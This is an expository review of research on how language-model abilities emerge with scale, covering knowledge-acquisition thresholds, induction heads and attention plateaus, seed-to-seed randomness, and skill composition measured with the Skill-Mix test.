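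In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how loss falls as the amount of training text grows. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the results of models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from word frequencies instead and derives how loss scales from how vocabulary grows in longer texts.

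Individual skills could be learned abruptly under any of these rival theories. A more direct test is to add a known body of knowledge to the training text and see when models of different sizes learn it.

### Invented biographies in web text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, ran this test with biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, chosen at random and phrased in varying sentences. The researchers mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and trained models of the Pythia design from scratch. They counted a fact as learned if the model completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.4%.

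They first varied the number of parameters from 14 million to 410 million, keeping the share of biographies and the total of 32 billion training tokens fixed. Accuracy on 320,000 biographies stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then climbed quickly to more than 60%. When biographies made up a larger share of the training data, smaller models could learn them.

Next, they kept the model size fixed and varied the share. These are the averages for three seeds of a 70-million-parameter model:

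| Biographies' share of training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The rise was steeper for a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies. Its accuracy was still near zero at a 30% share but reached 80% at a 40% share. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed a similar threshold in shorter runs with fewer biographies.

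These jumps also appear in the validation loss, a continuous measure, so exact match doesn't cause them. The three seeds gave similar results, and above the threshold the standard deviations were about 3 percentage points. Because of the cost of training, the researchers didn't repeat every experiment with several seeds.

Training for longer barely helped when the share was too low. At a share of 20%, the researchers extended the 70-million-parameter model's training to 512 billion tokens, which repeated each biography about 3,000 times, but the model's accuracy remained near zero. The 410-million-parameter model also failed after about 200 repetitions of each biography.

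A lack of storage capacity doesn't explain this. Gu and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate that a well-trained model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or 140 million bits for a model with 70 million parameters. Each biography contains about 46 bits of information besides the name, given the number of possible dates, cities and other details. All 320,000 biographies therefore contain about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of the model's estimated capacity.

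### The knapsack argument

When a model trains only on equally frequent facts, the amount it stores again grows in proportion to its number of parameters. There is no threshold, because the model has nothing else to store. Gu's group compares training on a mixture to packing a knapsack. The lowest overall loss comes from using each unit of capacity where it reduces the loss most. For a small model, that may always be on the web text.

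Suppose that using m units of capacity for web text leaves a loss of 100/m above the floor. One more unit then reduces the loss by about 100/m². Storing all the biographies takes 10 units, and each of those units reduces the loss by 1. At m = 5, another unit for web text is worth about 4, so it is the better use. The two uses are equally valuable at m = 10. Beyond that point, all extra capacity goes to biographies until the model has stored every one:

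| Total capacity | Used for web text | Used for biographies | Biographies stored | If training on biographies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

If the biographies are half as frequent in the mixture, each unit used for them reduces the loss by 0.5. It is then better to use units for web text until m reaches about 14.1, so a model with 14 units stores none of the biographies, compared with 40% before. This is the threshold in the mixing ratio. Training for longer doesn't change the relative value of the two uses, which would explain why 3,000 repetitions didn't help.

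In this example, accuracy should rise from 0 to 100% as capacity grows by the amount needed to store the biographies. For 320,000 biographies, that is about 15 million bits, or some 7 million parameters at 2 bits each. Gu tested no model sizes between 70 million and 160 million parameters, so a rise this narrow would look like a single jump.

More generally, if the loss on web text falls with capacity M as 1/M^α, a fact is worth storing once its frequency in the whole mixture exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Larger models should therefore learn rarer facts.

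### Testing the argument

The argument has a surprising consequence: removing some of the biographies can help a model learn more of them. If their total share stays the same, each remaining biography appears more often and may pass the threshold. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter model at a share of 20%:

| Different biographies in the training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
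| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

The figures suggest that the test always covered the original 1.28 million people. If so, a result of 23.5% means the model learned nearly all of the quarter that remained. The step from 800,000 to 720,000 is striking because each biography became only about 11% more frequent.

In a test of the threshold formula on 10,000 biographies that appeared at very different frequencies, the threshold frequency fell as model size grew, with an exponent of 1.15. The formula predicts an exponent of 1.28, based on how the loss on web text fell in the same experiment.

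The researchers tested models on real facts using PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions based on Wikidata, with Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often the web mentions each fact. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the popularity threshold again roughly followed a power law. The relationship is loose, so using it to estimate GPT-4's size gave a wide range, with a central estimate of 514 billion parameters and a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

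Merullo's results also show a lower threshold for the larger model, but a weaker effect of size. The threshold for OLMo-7B was about a quarter of that for OLMo-1B, whereas Gu's measured exponent would make it about a ninth. These figures need not agree, because Merullo's threshold is the number of mentions needed for a linear map to form, while Gu's is how frequent a fact must be for the model to recall it.

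Forgetting is another possible reason for a threshold. If a model sees a fact too rarely, it may forget it before the next mention, however many mentions there are in total. Gu's group cites a 2024 study in which Hoyeon Chang and colleagues inserted new facts during training, tracked the loss on them, and suggested that such a threshold exists. Forgetting could also explain why removing biographies helps. The knapsack argument has the advantage of predicting how the threshold changes with model size, and that prediction was fairly accurate. But it assumes an ideal learner that always reaches the lowest loss its capacity allows, which real training doesn't guarantee.

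### From facts to procedures

The same kind of threshold appears when a model has to learn a calculation. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages, removed every document that contained the word "slope", and replaced them with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points whose coordinates were whole numbers from 0 to 99. They mixed this collection with general web text and tested the models on new, randomly generated problems. Accuracy again stayed low until the model size or the collection's share of the training text passed a threshold, then rose quickly.

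In a typical run with a share of 40%, the model saw fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems, yet it solved 60% of the test problems. Memorized answers can't explain this success, and the researchers conclude that the model learned a general procedure.

The model may still have memorized part of the calculation. A slope depends only on the difference in x and the difference in y, and there are only about 39,000 possible pairs of differences. With 3.5 million examples, almost every test problem would share both differences with a training problem. A model that can subtract could then look up the slope, which is close to the swapping of equivalent parts that k-coverage describes.

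A second task makes this less likely. The model had to find the largest of 30 numbers between 0 and 99, and there are 10^60 possible lists. A 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 3,500 different lists, and accuracy again rose abruptly with both model size and share.

Gu's group expects sharp rises to be harder to see in collections such as Wikipedia, where facts differ in both frequency and difficulty. Each fact or procedure may have its own threshold, but the average over many of them would rise gradually. The knapsack argument therefore explains the threshold on MMLU poorly, because MMLU covers 57 subjects.

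Arithmetic with numbers of a fixed length is a better candidate. GPT-3's accuracy on it may have jumped between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters because a procedure for addition became worth storing only in the larger model. Checking this would require knowing how often worked sums appeared in GPT-3's training text and how much capacity such a procedure needs.

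## Learning which earlier words to attend to

To add 347 and 512, a model has to combine 7 with 2, 4 with 1 and 3 with 5. The digits in each pair are several tokens apart, so being able to add digits doesn't help unless the model also attends to the right ones. If a model learns this attention pattern abruptly, its accuracy at addition could rise abruptly too.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

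A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. Every head has its own queries, keys and values, and so its own attention pattern. Suppose a model has read the tokens

7 3 9 5 7 3

and has to predict the next one. The first time "7 3" appeared, 9 came next. Two heads in different layers can use this:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of the 9 now also holds the information that a 3 came before it.
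2. In a later layer, a second head forms a query from the current token, 3. The query matches the keys of positions that come after a 3, so this head attends to the 9.
3. The second head copies what it attends to, which raises the score of 9 as the next token.

The second head is called an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and makes that token more probable as the next one. The procedure is the same for any tokens, so the head can continue a sequence that never occurred in the training text.

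As with stored patterns, the right position needs a larger score advantage when it has more competitors, so it is harder for the head to select in a longer text.

### An early jump at every model size

Olsson's group measured how much a model gains from a longer context by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The difference was below 0.15 early in training and rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same period in which induction heads formed. On a passage from *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

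Models with one layer can't chain two heads, and they showed no such jump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include information about the previous token, one-layer models improved as well. Removing the induction heads from small models took away much of the benefit of context, but the researchers did not run this test on their largest models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on an artificial sequence task. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance.

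Models can learn some tasks from a prompt with little copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters but left out the loss on every token that an induction head could predict, which made up 32% of the text. The model was 66% less accurate at repeating random tokens than a normally trained model. The researchers also tested both models on 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China. When no example in the prompt shared the correct answer, the first model averaged 22.1% accuracy, compared with 15.1% for the normal one. It acquired these abilities without the usual sudden change in loss.

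Induction heads also form at about the same time in small and large models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which they start to form:

N = 570,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of sequences in each training step and C is their length in tokens. Varying the number of parameters from 50 million to 7 billion made no significant difference. For the Pythia models, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives about 0.8 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) likewise found that most of the final induction heads in three larger models were in place within the first 2% of training, although many other induction heads that formed early later faded.

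Basic induction heads therefore can't explain a jump in accuracy between two fully trained models of different sizes, because both would have learned them early in training. Such a jump would require an attention pattern that smaller models learn late or not at all.

### When each Pythia run learns a task

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for abilities of this kind in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each size, each with a different seed. Most of the runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). The seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the training text, but every run uses the same amount of text.

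The researchers tested four short tasks:

- copying the last item of a repeated string of numbers
- completing a word that appeared earlier in the prompt
- continuing a numbered list
- choosing the right name in a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary"

A run counts as having acquired a task if the correct token is the most probable one at the end of training. The point of emergence is the first saved checkpoint at which the correct token is the most probable. For most of training, checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps, or about every 2 billion tokens.

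Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string of numbers, but all ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. On all four tasks, larger models succeeded more often and earlier on average. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) reports that in one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training and then quickly rose to about 0.6. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring rule can't have produced this jump.

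Each task consisted of a single prompt, and the results depend on the choice of prompt. When the researchers tried other strings of numbers, the same run often learned to copy them at different times. Only seven of the ten largest runs could copy every string. The researchers suggest that a model may learn the copying procedure at once but learn separately when to apply it.

### Inserting the later attention pattern

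To find out whether attention causes these jumps, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after each one:

1. They ran the later model on the prompt and recorded the attention weights of one head.
2. They ran the earlier model on the same prompt with those weights in place of the head's own. All of the earlier model's parameters stayed the same, so the head still passed on its own values.
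3. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose, and repeated this for every head.
4. They then inserted the patterns of up to 16 heads with the largest effects, all at once.

They excluded attention heads whose only change was to attend more to the first token from every position, a common change that has little to do with the task.

The inserted patterns recovered much of the improvement between the two checkpoints. In the copying example, the patterns from two heads recovered most of it. One head attended to the previous token and the other to the number to be copied. In the example with Mary and John, one head put much of its attention weight on "John" before the jump and most of it on "Mary" afterwards.

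The earlier model could evidently already turn information from the right token into the right answer. But the test doesn't show that the heads themselves had changed. Attention weights depend on queries and keys, which depend on all the layers below, so a head's new pattern may result from something a lower layer has just learned. The hard part of the task with Mary and John is working out which name appears only once, and a pattern that concentrates on "Mary" already contains the result.

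The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the prompt they were testing, so some of the recovery could be specific to that prompt. They checked this for the copying task by comparing the 16 most important heads for different strings. The sets overlapped by 23% on average, with a range of 7% to 46% across runs, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads. The runs therefore share some heads but not a single fixed mechanism.

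### A task with a known attention pattern

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task that defines it, called the sparse linear map. The model reads 16 random binary digits and has to produce 16 more. Computing each output is a parity task like those of Michaud's group. The output is 1 if an odd number of three particular inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the first output depends on inputs 2, 5 and 11, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0 because two of them are 1. Each output has its own set of three inputs, which stays the same throughout training.

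Finding two of the three inputs doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the model still has to guess. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs out of 16, and training gives little indication of which choices are close. The loss on an output therefore stays near 0.69, the value for random guessing, until the model finds all three. A one-layer transformer learned the outputs one at a time, and its total loss fell in steps. The researchers examined one of these steps and found that two attention heads had jointly concentrated on the right inputs.

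Adding a bonus to the attention scores of the right inputs removed the plateau. If a head gives each of the three inputs a weight of one third, it passes on their average, which is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The rest of the network then only has to learn that 1/3 and 1 mean "odd". When each output depended on eight inputs instead of three, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus but learned the task in under 1,000 steps with it.

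In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Starting with the attention layer from a fully trained model removed the plateau in the loss, but starting with that model's token vectors, or with the layer that processes each position after attention, did not. In normal training, the share of attention on the right positions rose gradually during the plateau, before the loss suddenly fell.

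Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain such plateaus as a feedback loop. At first, attention is spread evenly over all T tokens, so the relevant token has a weight of only 1/T and the network learns slowly how to use it. As the network gets better at using that token, training increases the attention to it, which speeds up further learning. In their simplified model, the length of the plateau is

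(√d × T / 2) × ln(ε × √d × T)

where d is the length of the token vectors and ε sets how far the loss must fall for the plateau to count as over. Doubling the context slightly more than doubles the plateau. If the relevant token appears B times in the context, the plateau is roughly B times shorter. In a standard two-layer transformer, the plateau also grew with the length of the context, but more slowly, as T^0.80.

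Larger models may find patterns sooner because they have more heads. In Baherwani's experiments, dividing the same total width among more heads made the linear map easier to learn, and the researchers compare each head to a lottery ticket. If each head independently had a 2% chance of finding a pattern during training, 15% of models with 8 heads would find it, as would 48% with 32 heads and 92% with 128. Real heads aren't independent, but the calculation shows how the chance of success could rise gradually with size. Extra layers didn't help. A one-layer model solved the task, while models with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve it in 10,000 steps.

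### Runs that either succeed or fail

It takes far more than ten runs to show how the odds of success change with model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low accuracy, with few runs in between. The two groups remained visible when the researchers used a continuous score based on the loss.

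As the models grew, the most common accuracy among runs jumped at a certain size. The average accuracy and the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The main exception was the step from two to three layers, where successful runs suddenly appeared. The researchers interpret this step as reaching the minimum capacity for the task, which they argue can be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

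An example with made-up numbers shows how gradually changing odds can look like a jump. Suppose that a successful run has an accuracy of 90% and a failed one 5%:

| Relative size | Runs that succeed | Average accuracy | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 40% | 39% | 5% | 90% |
| 8 | 75% | 69% | 90% | 90% |
| 16 | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

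The average over many runs rises steadily, but researchers who train only one model of each size get a series like A or B. With these odds, about 70% of such series jump once from 5% to 90% and never fall back, and another 29% go up and down. The single jump comes at size 8 in 32% of all series and at size 4 in 22%. Someone with only series A might conclude that the ability requires a model of size 8, although 40% of size 4 models have it.

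Zhao and colleagues also found two peaks in MMLU scores, but the result is only partly comparable with the published jumps. To save computation, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open 0.5-billion-parameter model, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, repeating the process with 80 different resets. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one group of runs scored about 0% and another scored 25% or more. A 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or more with the same mixture.

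The low group failed to produce valid answer letters, so the split is mainly between models that learned the format and models that didn't. In Wei and colleagues' MMLU results, the small models already scored 25% and the large ones scored higher. Random differences in learning the format don't explain that improvement.

A training run can fail even when the model has enough capacity to succeed. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Only the second rule is correct for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Most six-layer runs scored 100% on such sentences, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the first rule. Three-layer runs clustered around 70% and applied neither rule consistently.

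### Larger models and longer tasks

Much of language-model training depends little on the random seed. Van der Wal's group found that average accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar across seeds. Only two of their 50 runs were clear outliers, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that nine Pythia runs with 160 million parameters all scored below chance at one stage of training on a task with a repeated name. Aoyama's formula for induction heads also held across three seeds.

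These findings don't rule out random differences on single tasks. On individual multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement between models trained with different random seeds, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Averaging over many questions hides such differences. Perhaps models learn widely useful patterns at predictable times, while chance matters more for patterns that are rarely useful or hard to find.

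The Pythia results suggest how abrupt learning during training could produce a jump between model sizes. Suppose a model with 6.7 billion parameters needs 400 billion tokens of training to learn to line up the digits of a sum, and one with 13 billion parameters needs 200 billion. If training stops at 300 billion, as it did for GPT-3, only the larger model can add. The smaller model could also have learned the pattern with more training, and the two models' overall losses would differ only slightly.

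Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-3. Baherwani's evidence covers only four short tasks and models of up to 410 million parameters, and published results usually include only one run per model size. Repeating the study with larger models would require many expensive runs with saved checkpoints. Van der Wal's group mentions an earlier project that trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, but its checkpoints are not public. Zucchet and colleagues caution that the published jumps could come from longer training, greater capacity or both.

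A larger model may also have several ways to do the same task. Feucht, Todd and colleagues found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) that some induction heads copy individual tokens while others copy whole words or their meanings. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. If several patterns can each support a task, accuracy could rise in smaller steps as the model learns them. Accuracy is more likely to rise late and sharply on a long task that needs several patterns at once.

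## Combining skills that were never seen together

A model can have every skill a task needs and still fail at composition, which is using two or more skills in one answer. Suppose someone asks for two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". A model may be able to write each separately, and it may have read a passage about sewing that contains both. Neither fact shows that it could write such a passage without having read one. Testing that requires combinations that don't appear in the training text.

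In this example, neither skill depends on the other's result. Skills can also be chained, so that one is applied to the result of another, as in the two-step tasks that Chang's group used to study k-coverage.

### From lower loss to sets of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, derived composition from the scaling law, without modelling how training works. They start from five premises:

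1. Understanding language takes a large number of skills, and text comes in pieces of between a paragraph and a few pages.
2. Each text piece needs k skills, which chance picks independently. One can draw this as a bipartite graph, with skills on one side, text pieces on the other, and a line from each text piece to every skill it needs.
3. Multiple-choice questions inserted into a text piece can test whether a model understands it. One example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", followed by the question of who feared violence. A model that wavers evenly between the two groups has a loss of 0.69 on this question, while a human reader has none.
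4. The average loss on such questions is close to the model's excess loss, the part above the floor E in the scaling law.
5. Excess loss roughly halves when the number of parameters and the amount of training text both grow tenfold. This takes about a hundred times as much computation.

A text piece counts as a mistake if the total loss on its questions is at least 0.5. If the average loss per text piece is δ, then the share of text pieces that are mistakes, θ, is at most 2δ.

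A low θ doesn't yet guarantee anything about a particular skill, because all the mistakes could fall on texts that need the same few skills. Arora and Goyal limit this by counting. Take a group that makes up a share α of all skills, and let q be the share of the mistaken texts' lines that lead to this group. With random lines, q should be close to α. A larger q is almost impossible in a big collection of text once

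k × θ × D > H

where H = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) and D = q log(q/α) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − α)). H reflects how many ways there are to choose the mistaken texts. The left side reflects how unlikely it is that any one choice hits the group so hard. At the limit, the skills in the group have mistakes in a share qθ/α of their texts.

For example, suppose that 10% of text pieces are mistakes. The condition then gives the following guarantee for at least 80% of the skills:

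| Skills per text piece | Share of a skill's texts with mistakes, at most |
|---|---|
| 4 | 40% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 24% |

These are worst cases, since the average is 10%. Texts that mix more skills give a better guarantee because mistakes can't concentrate as heavily on a few skills.

To extend their guarantee from single skills to pairs, Arora and Goyal join the text pieces two by two. Each original piece needs k random skills, and the model makes mistakes on a share θ of them. A joined piece therefore needs 2k random skills, or k random pairs, and the share of joined pieces with a mistake is at most 2θ. If greater scale halves the loss, that bound returns to θ, and the guarantee for single skills then holds for pairs. With eight skills per text piece, a model that makes mistakes on 5% of pieces makes mistakes at most 31% of the time on at least 80% of pairs. Another tenfold increase in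 parameters and text gives the same guarantee for sets of four skills, and one more gives it for sets of eight.

### What the conclusion rests on

The argument relies mainly on the scaling law, which describes the loss on held-out text. If ordinary text mixes skills at random, held-out text contains many combinations of skills that the training text lacks. A model that predicts held-out text well must therefore be able to handle new combinations. The theory explains why a model with low loss should have this ability, but not how the network combines the skills.

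The most doubtful premise is that skills mix at random. The vocabulary of organic chemistry usually appears alongside chemical reasoning and seldom alongside rhyme. If most skills usually appear with the same few others, a low loss may only reflect success on familiar combinations, and the mistakes can be concentrated in the rare ones. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as news and mathematics, but they still assume that skills mix at random within each cluster, and their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls in any one of them.

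The guarantee also weights skills by how often they come up in text, so a model could meet it and still fail completely at a rare skill, such as adding three-digit numbers.

The theory predicts that models can handle steadily larger sets of skills as the loss falls, without a sudden jump. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence".

### Counting the combinations

A thousand skills form about 8.25 trillion possible sets of five. RedPajama, an open training collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, has fewer than 50 billion sentences. Even if a three-sentence passage started at each sentence and every passage showed five skills, the collection would contain at most 0.6% of the possible sets. A model trained on this collection that succeeds on a much larger share of randomly chosen sets must have handled some that were absent from its training data.

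How far the possible sets of skills outnumber those in the training text depends on how many skills each passage shows. A passage with ten skills contains 252 different sets of five, so 50 billion such passages contain 12.6 trillion, enough in principle to include every set. With larger sets, the possible sets again outnumber those in the text. Arora and Goyal's example has 10,000 skills in sets of eight, which makes about 2.5 × 10^27 sets, while the training text has 10^13 tokens.

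A thousand skills form only 499,500 pairs, and a large body of text could easily include most of them many times. A model that succeeds on a new set of five skills may be combining pairs that appeared in its training data.

### The Skill-Mix test

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment based on the counting argument. It uses 101 language skills that Wikipedia describes, such as metaphor, red herring and spatial reasoning, and 100 uncommon topics, such as beekeeping and duelling. Each question names a random topic and k random skills, with a definition and an example of each skill. The model has to show all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences about the topic, and it gets one chance to improve its answer.

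GPT-4 graded the answers, giving one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the required length. For each k, each model got 100 combinations and tried each one three times, with the best score counting. The table gives the share of combinations with full marks. The researchers stopped raising k for a model once its share fell below 5%.

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
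|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

Only the three LLaMA-2 models allow a clean comparison of sizes, because they had the same training text. Their results on pairs improve gradually, as Arora and Goyal would expect, though there are only three sizes. The scores also depend on the grader. LLaMA-2 70B, grading a smaller sample, gave the same three models 53%, 63% and 90% on pairs. It was generally more lenient than GPT-4 and was biased towards models from its own family.

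Full marks are all-or-nothing, so part of the fall from left to right comes from the scoring rule. GPT-4 still earned 84% of the skill points on sets of six, allowing for the other criteria. But the rule doesn't explain all of the fall. If GPT-4 had shown each skill as reliably as in pairs, independently of the others, it would have earned full marks on 0.94³, or 83%, of the sets of six, but it did so on only 29%.

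### Were the combinations really new?

With only 101 skills, simple counting is no longer enough. They form 79 million sets of five, or 7.9 billion with the topics, fewer than the sentences in RedPajama. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how often each skill and topic occurs. They had GPT-4 look for them in thousands of random three-sentence passages and removed 17 skills that appeared in at least 5% of passages. The remaining skills had an average frequency of at most 1.44%, and the topics 0.22%. If all of these occur independently, the expected number of passages with a given set of five skills and a given topic is at most

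0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

so the collection contains at most about 7% of such combinations. For sets of six, the figure is 0.1%.

On the strictest version of the test, which leaves out common skills and gives no points for a skill that the answer mentions by name, GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the sets of five skills and 8% of the sets of six. Yu and colleagues conclude that, even if GPT-4 succeeded on every combination in the collection, at least a third of its successes with sets of five and most of those with sets of six were on combinations that weren't in it.

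The evidence for sets of five is weak. The scores seem to come from the original 100 combinations, minus those with a common skill. About 39 sets of five would remain, so 12% is about five successes, and by the estimate, nearly three of the 39 could already be in the collection. About 32 sets of six would remain, so 8% is only two or three successes, but the expected number of those 32 sets already in the collection is about 0.03.

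The argument weakens further if skills cluster in the same texts. Suppose the skills occur only in half of the collection and mix freely there. A given pair is then twice as common as independence implies, a given set of five is 16 times as common, and a given set of six is 32 times as common. The estimate for sets of five rises from 0.07 to about 1.1 passages per combination, which leaves no evidence of novelty. The estimate for sets of six rises only to about 3%, still below GPT-4's 8%. Yu's group checked independence only for pairs, because checking larger sets was too expensive. GPT-4's training text may also have been larger than RedPajama, but ten times as much text would by itself raise the estimate for sets of six only to 1%.

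The objection that real combinations are far from random defeats the argument for sets of five but probably not for sets of six. The objection is stronger against conclusions about everyday tasks, because useful combinations, such as arithmetic with units of money, are common in text, and success on them is weak evidence of composition. Skill-Mix draws its sets at random, but the researchers first removed skills that combine poorly with others, such as situational irony, so the scores probably overstate how well the models could combine arbitrary skills.

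### Teaching the parts and teaching the combination

If composition followed from having the parts, teaching each skill separately would be enough. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tested this by training LLaMA-2 13B further on short texts that GPT-4 had written for Skill-Mix. These are the shares with full marks on 53 literary and rhetorical skills:

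| Further training on | One skill | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Single skills | 87% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Single skills and pairs | 88% | 50% | 12% | 1% |
| Single skills, pairs and sets of three | 89% | 51% | 24% | 8% |

Training on single skills made the model much better at each one but no better at pairs. If the skills had worked independently, 87% on single skills would have meant about 76% on pairs. Mistral 7B, another open model, did improve on pairs after training on single skills alone, from 18% to 43%, so weakness at single skills had been at least part of its problem.

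The last row includes sets of four, although the training texts never combined more than three skills. The other 48 skills, from areas such as logic and common sense, appeared in the training texts only one at a time. On sets of three of these, the model improved from 4% to 37%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general skill of combining skills. Their results go beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers only sets no larger than those in the training text. The extra training may also have taught the model a more modest general skill, how to plan several devices within a few sentences.

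To check that GPT-4 wasn't rewarding its own style, they also had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus grade the answers for the full list of skills. With Claude grading, scores on sets of three skills rose from 7% to 57%, compared with 2% to 33% with GPT-4 grading. They ran each experiment with only one seed.

Chained skills can fail even more completely. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies soft prompts, short blocks of learned input vectors that make a model perform a task without changing its parameters. Each prompt was trained for one operation on strings of digits or short records. For example, shifting 26647378 to the left gives 66473782, and then swapping neighbouring digits gives 66747328.

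With both blocks in the same prompt, none of the seven models tested averaged more than 7.6% accuracy. When the researchers ran the model twice, using the first result as the input for the second operation, average accuracy was between 88% and 100%. On every digit pair, combined accuracy was clearly below the product of the two separate accuracies.

Yet the same digit blocks worked well next to operations they had been paired with in training, with a median accuracy of 100%. Compatibility even depended on which block performed an operation. The researchers retrained blocks alongside fixed partners, then replaced the partners with new blocks for the same operations. Median accuracy fell from 98.0% to 12.7% on one model and from 95.3% to 0.5% on another, although every replacement was at least 90% accurate on its own.

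*Skill Neologisms* (2026) reports a success with a similar method. Llama 3.2 3B learned new tokens for two kinds of logical argument, each from 300 examples that also included up to two other Skill-Mix skills. It could then use both kinds in one text, though no training example had combined them. This may have been easier because it doesn't require chaining the skills. On digit tasks with the same method, *When Skills Fail to Compose* reports an accuracy of about 13% with the skills in one order and between 44% and 90% in the other.

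Soft prompts are an artificial case, because training them leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. Still, they show that accuracy can be nearly perfect on each skill separately and close to zero on tasks that combine them.

### When skills become connected

Random-graph accounts attribute the jump in accuracy to the connections between skills. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) link two skills directly if the skills appear together often enough in the training text and the model has learned their prerequisites. Their central assumption is that links are transitive, so a model trained on examples that combine skill A with B, and B with C, can also combine A with C. The model can then do a task if paths of links connect all the skills the task needs.

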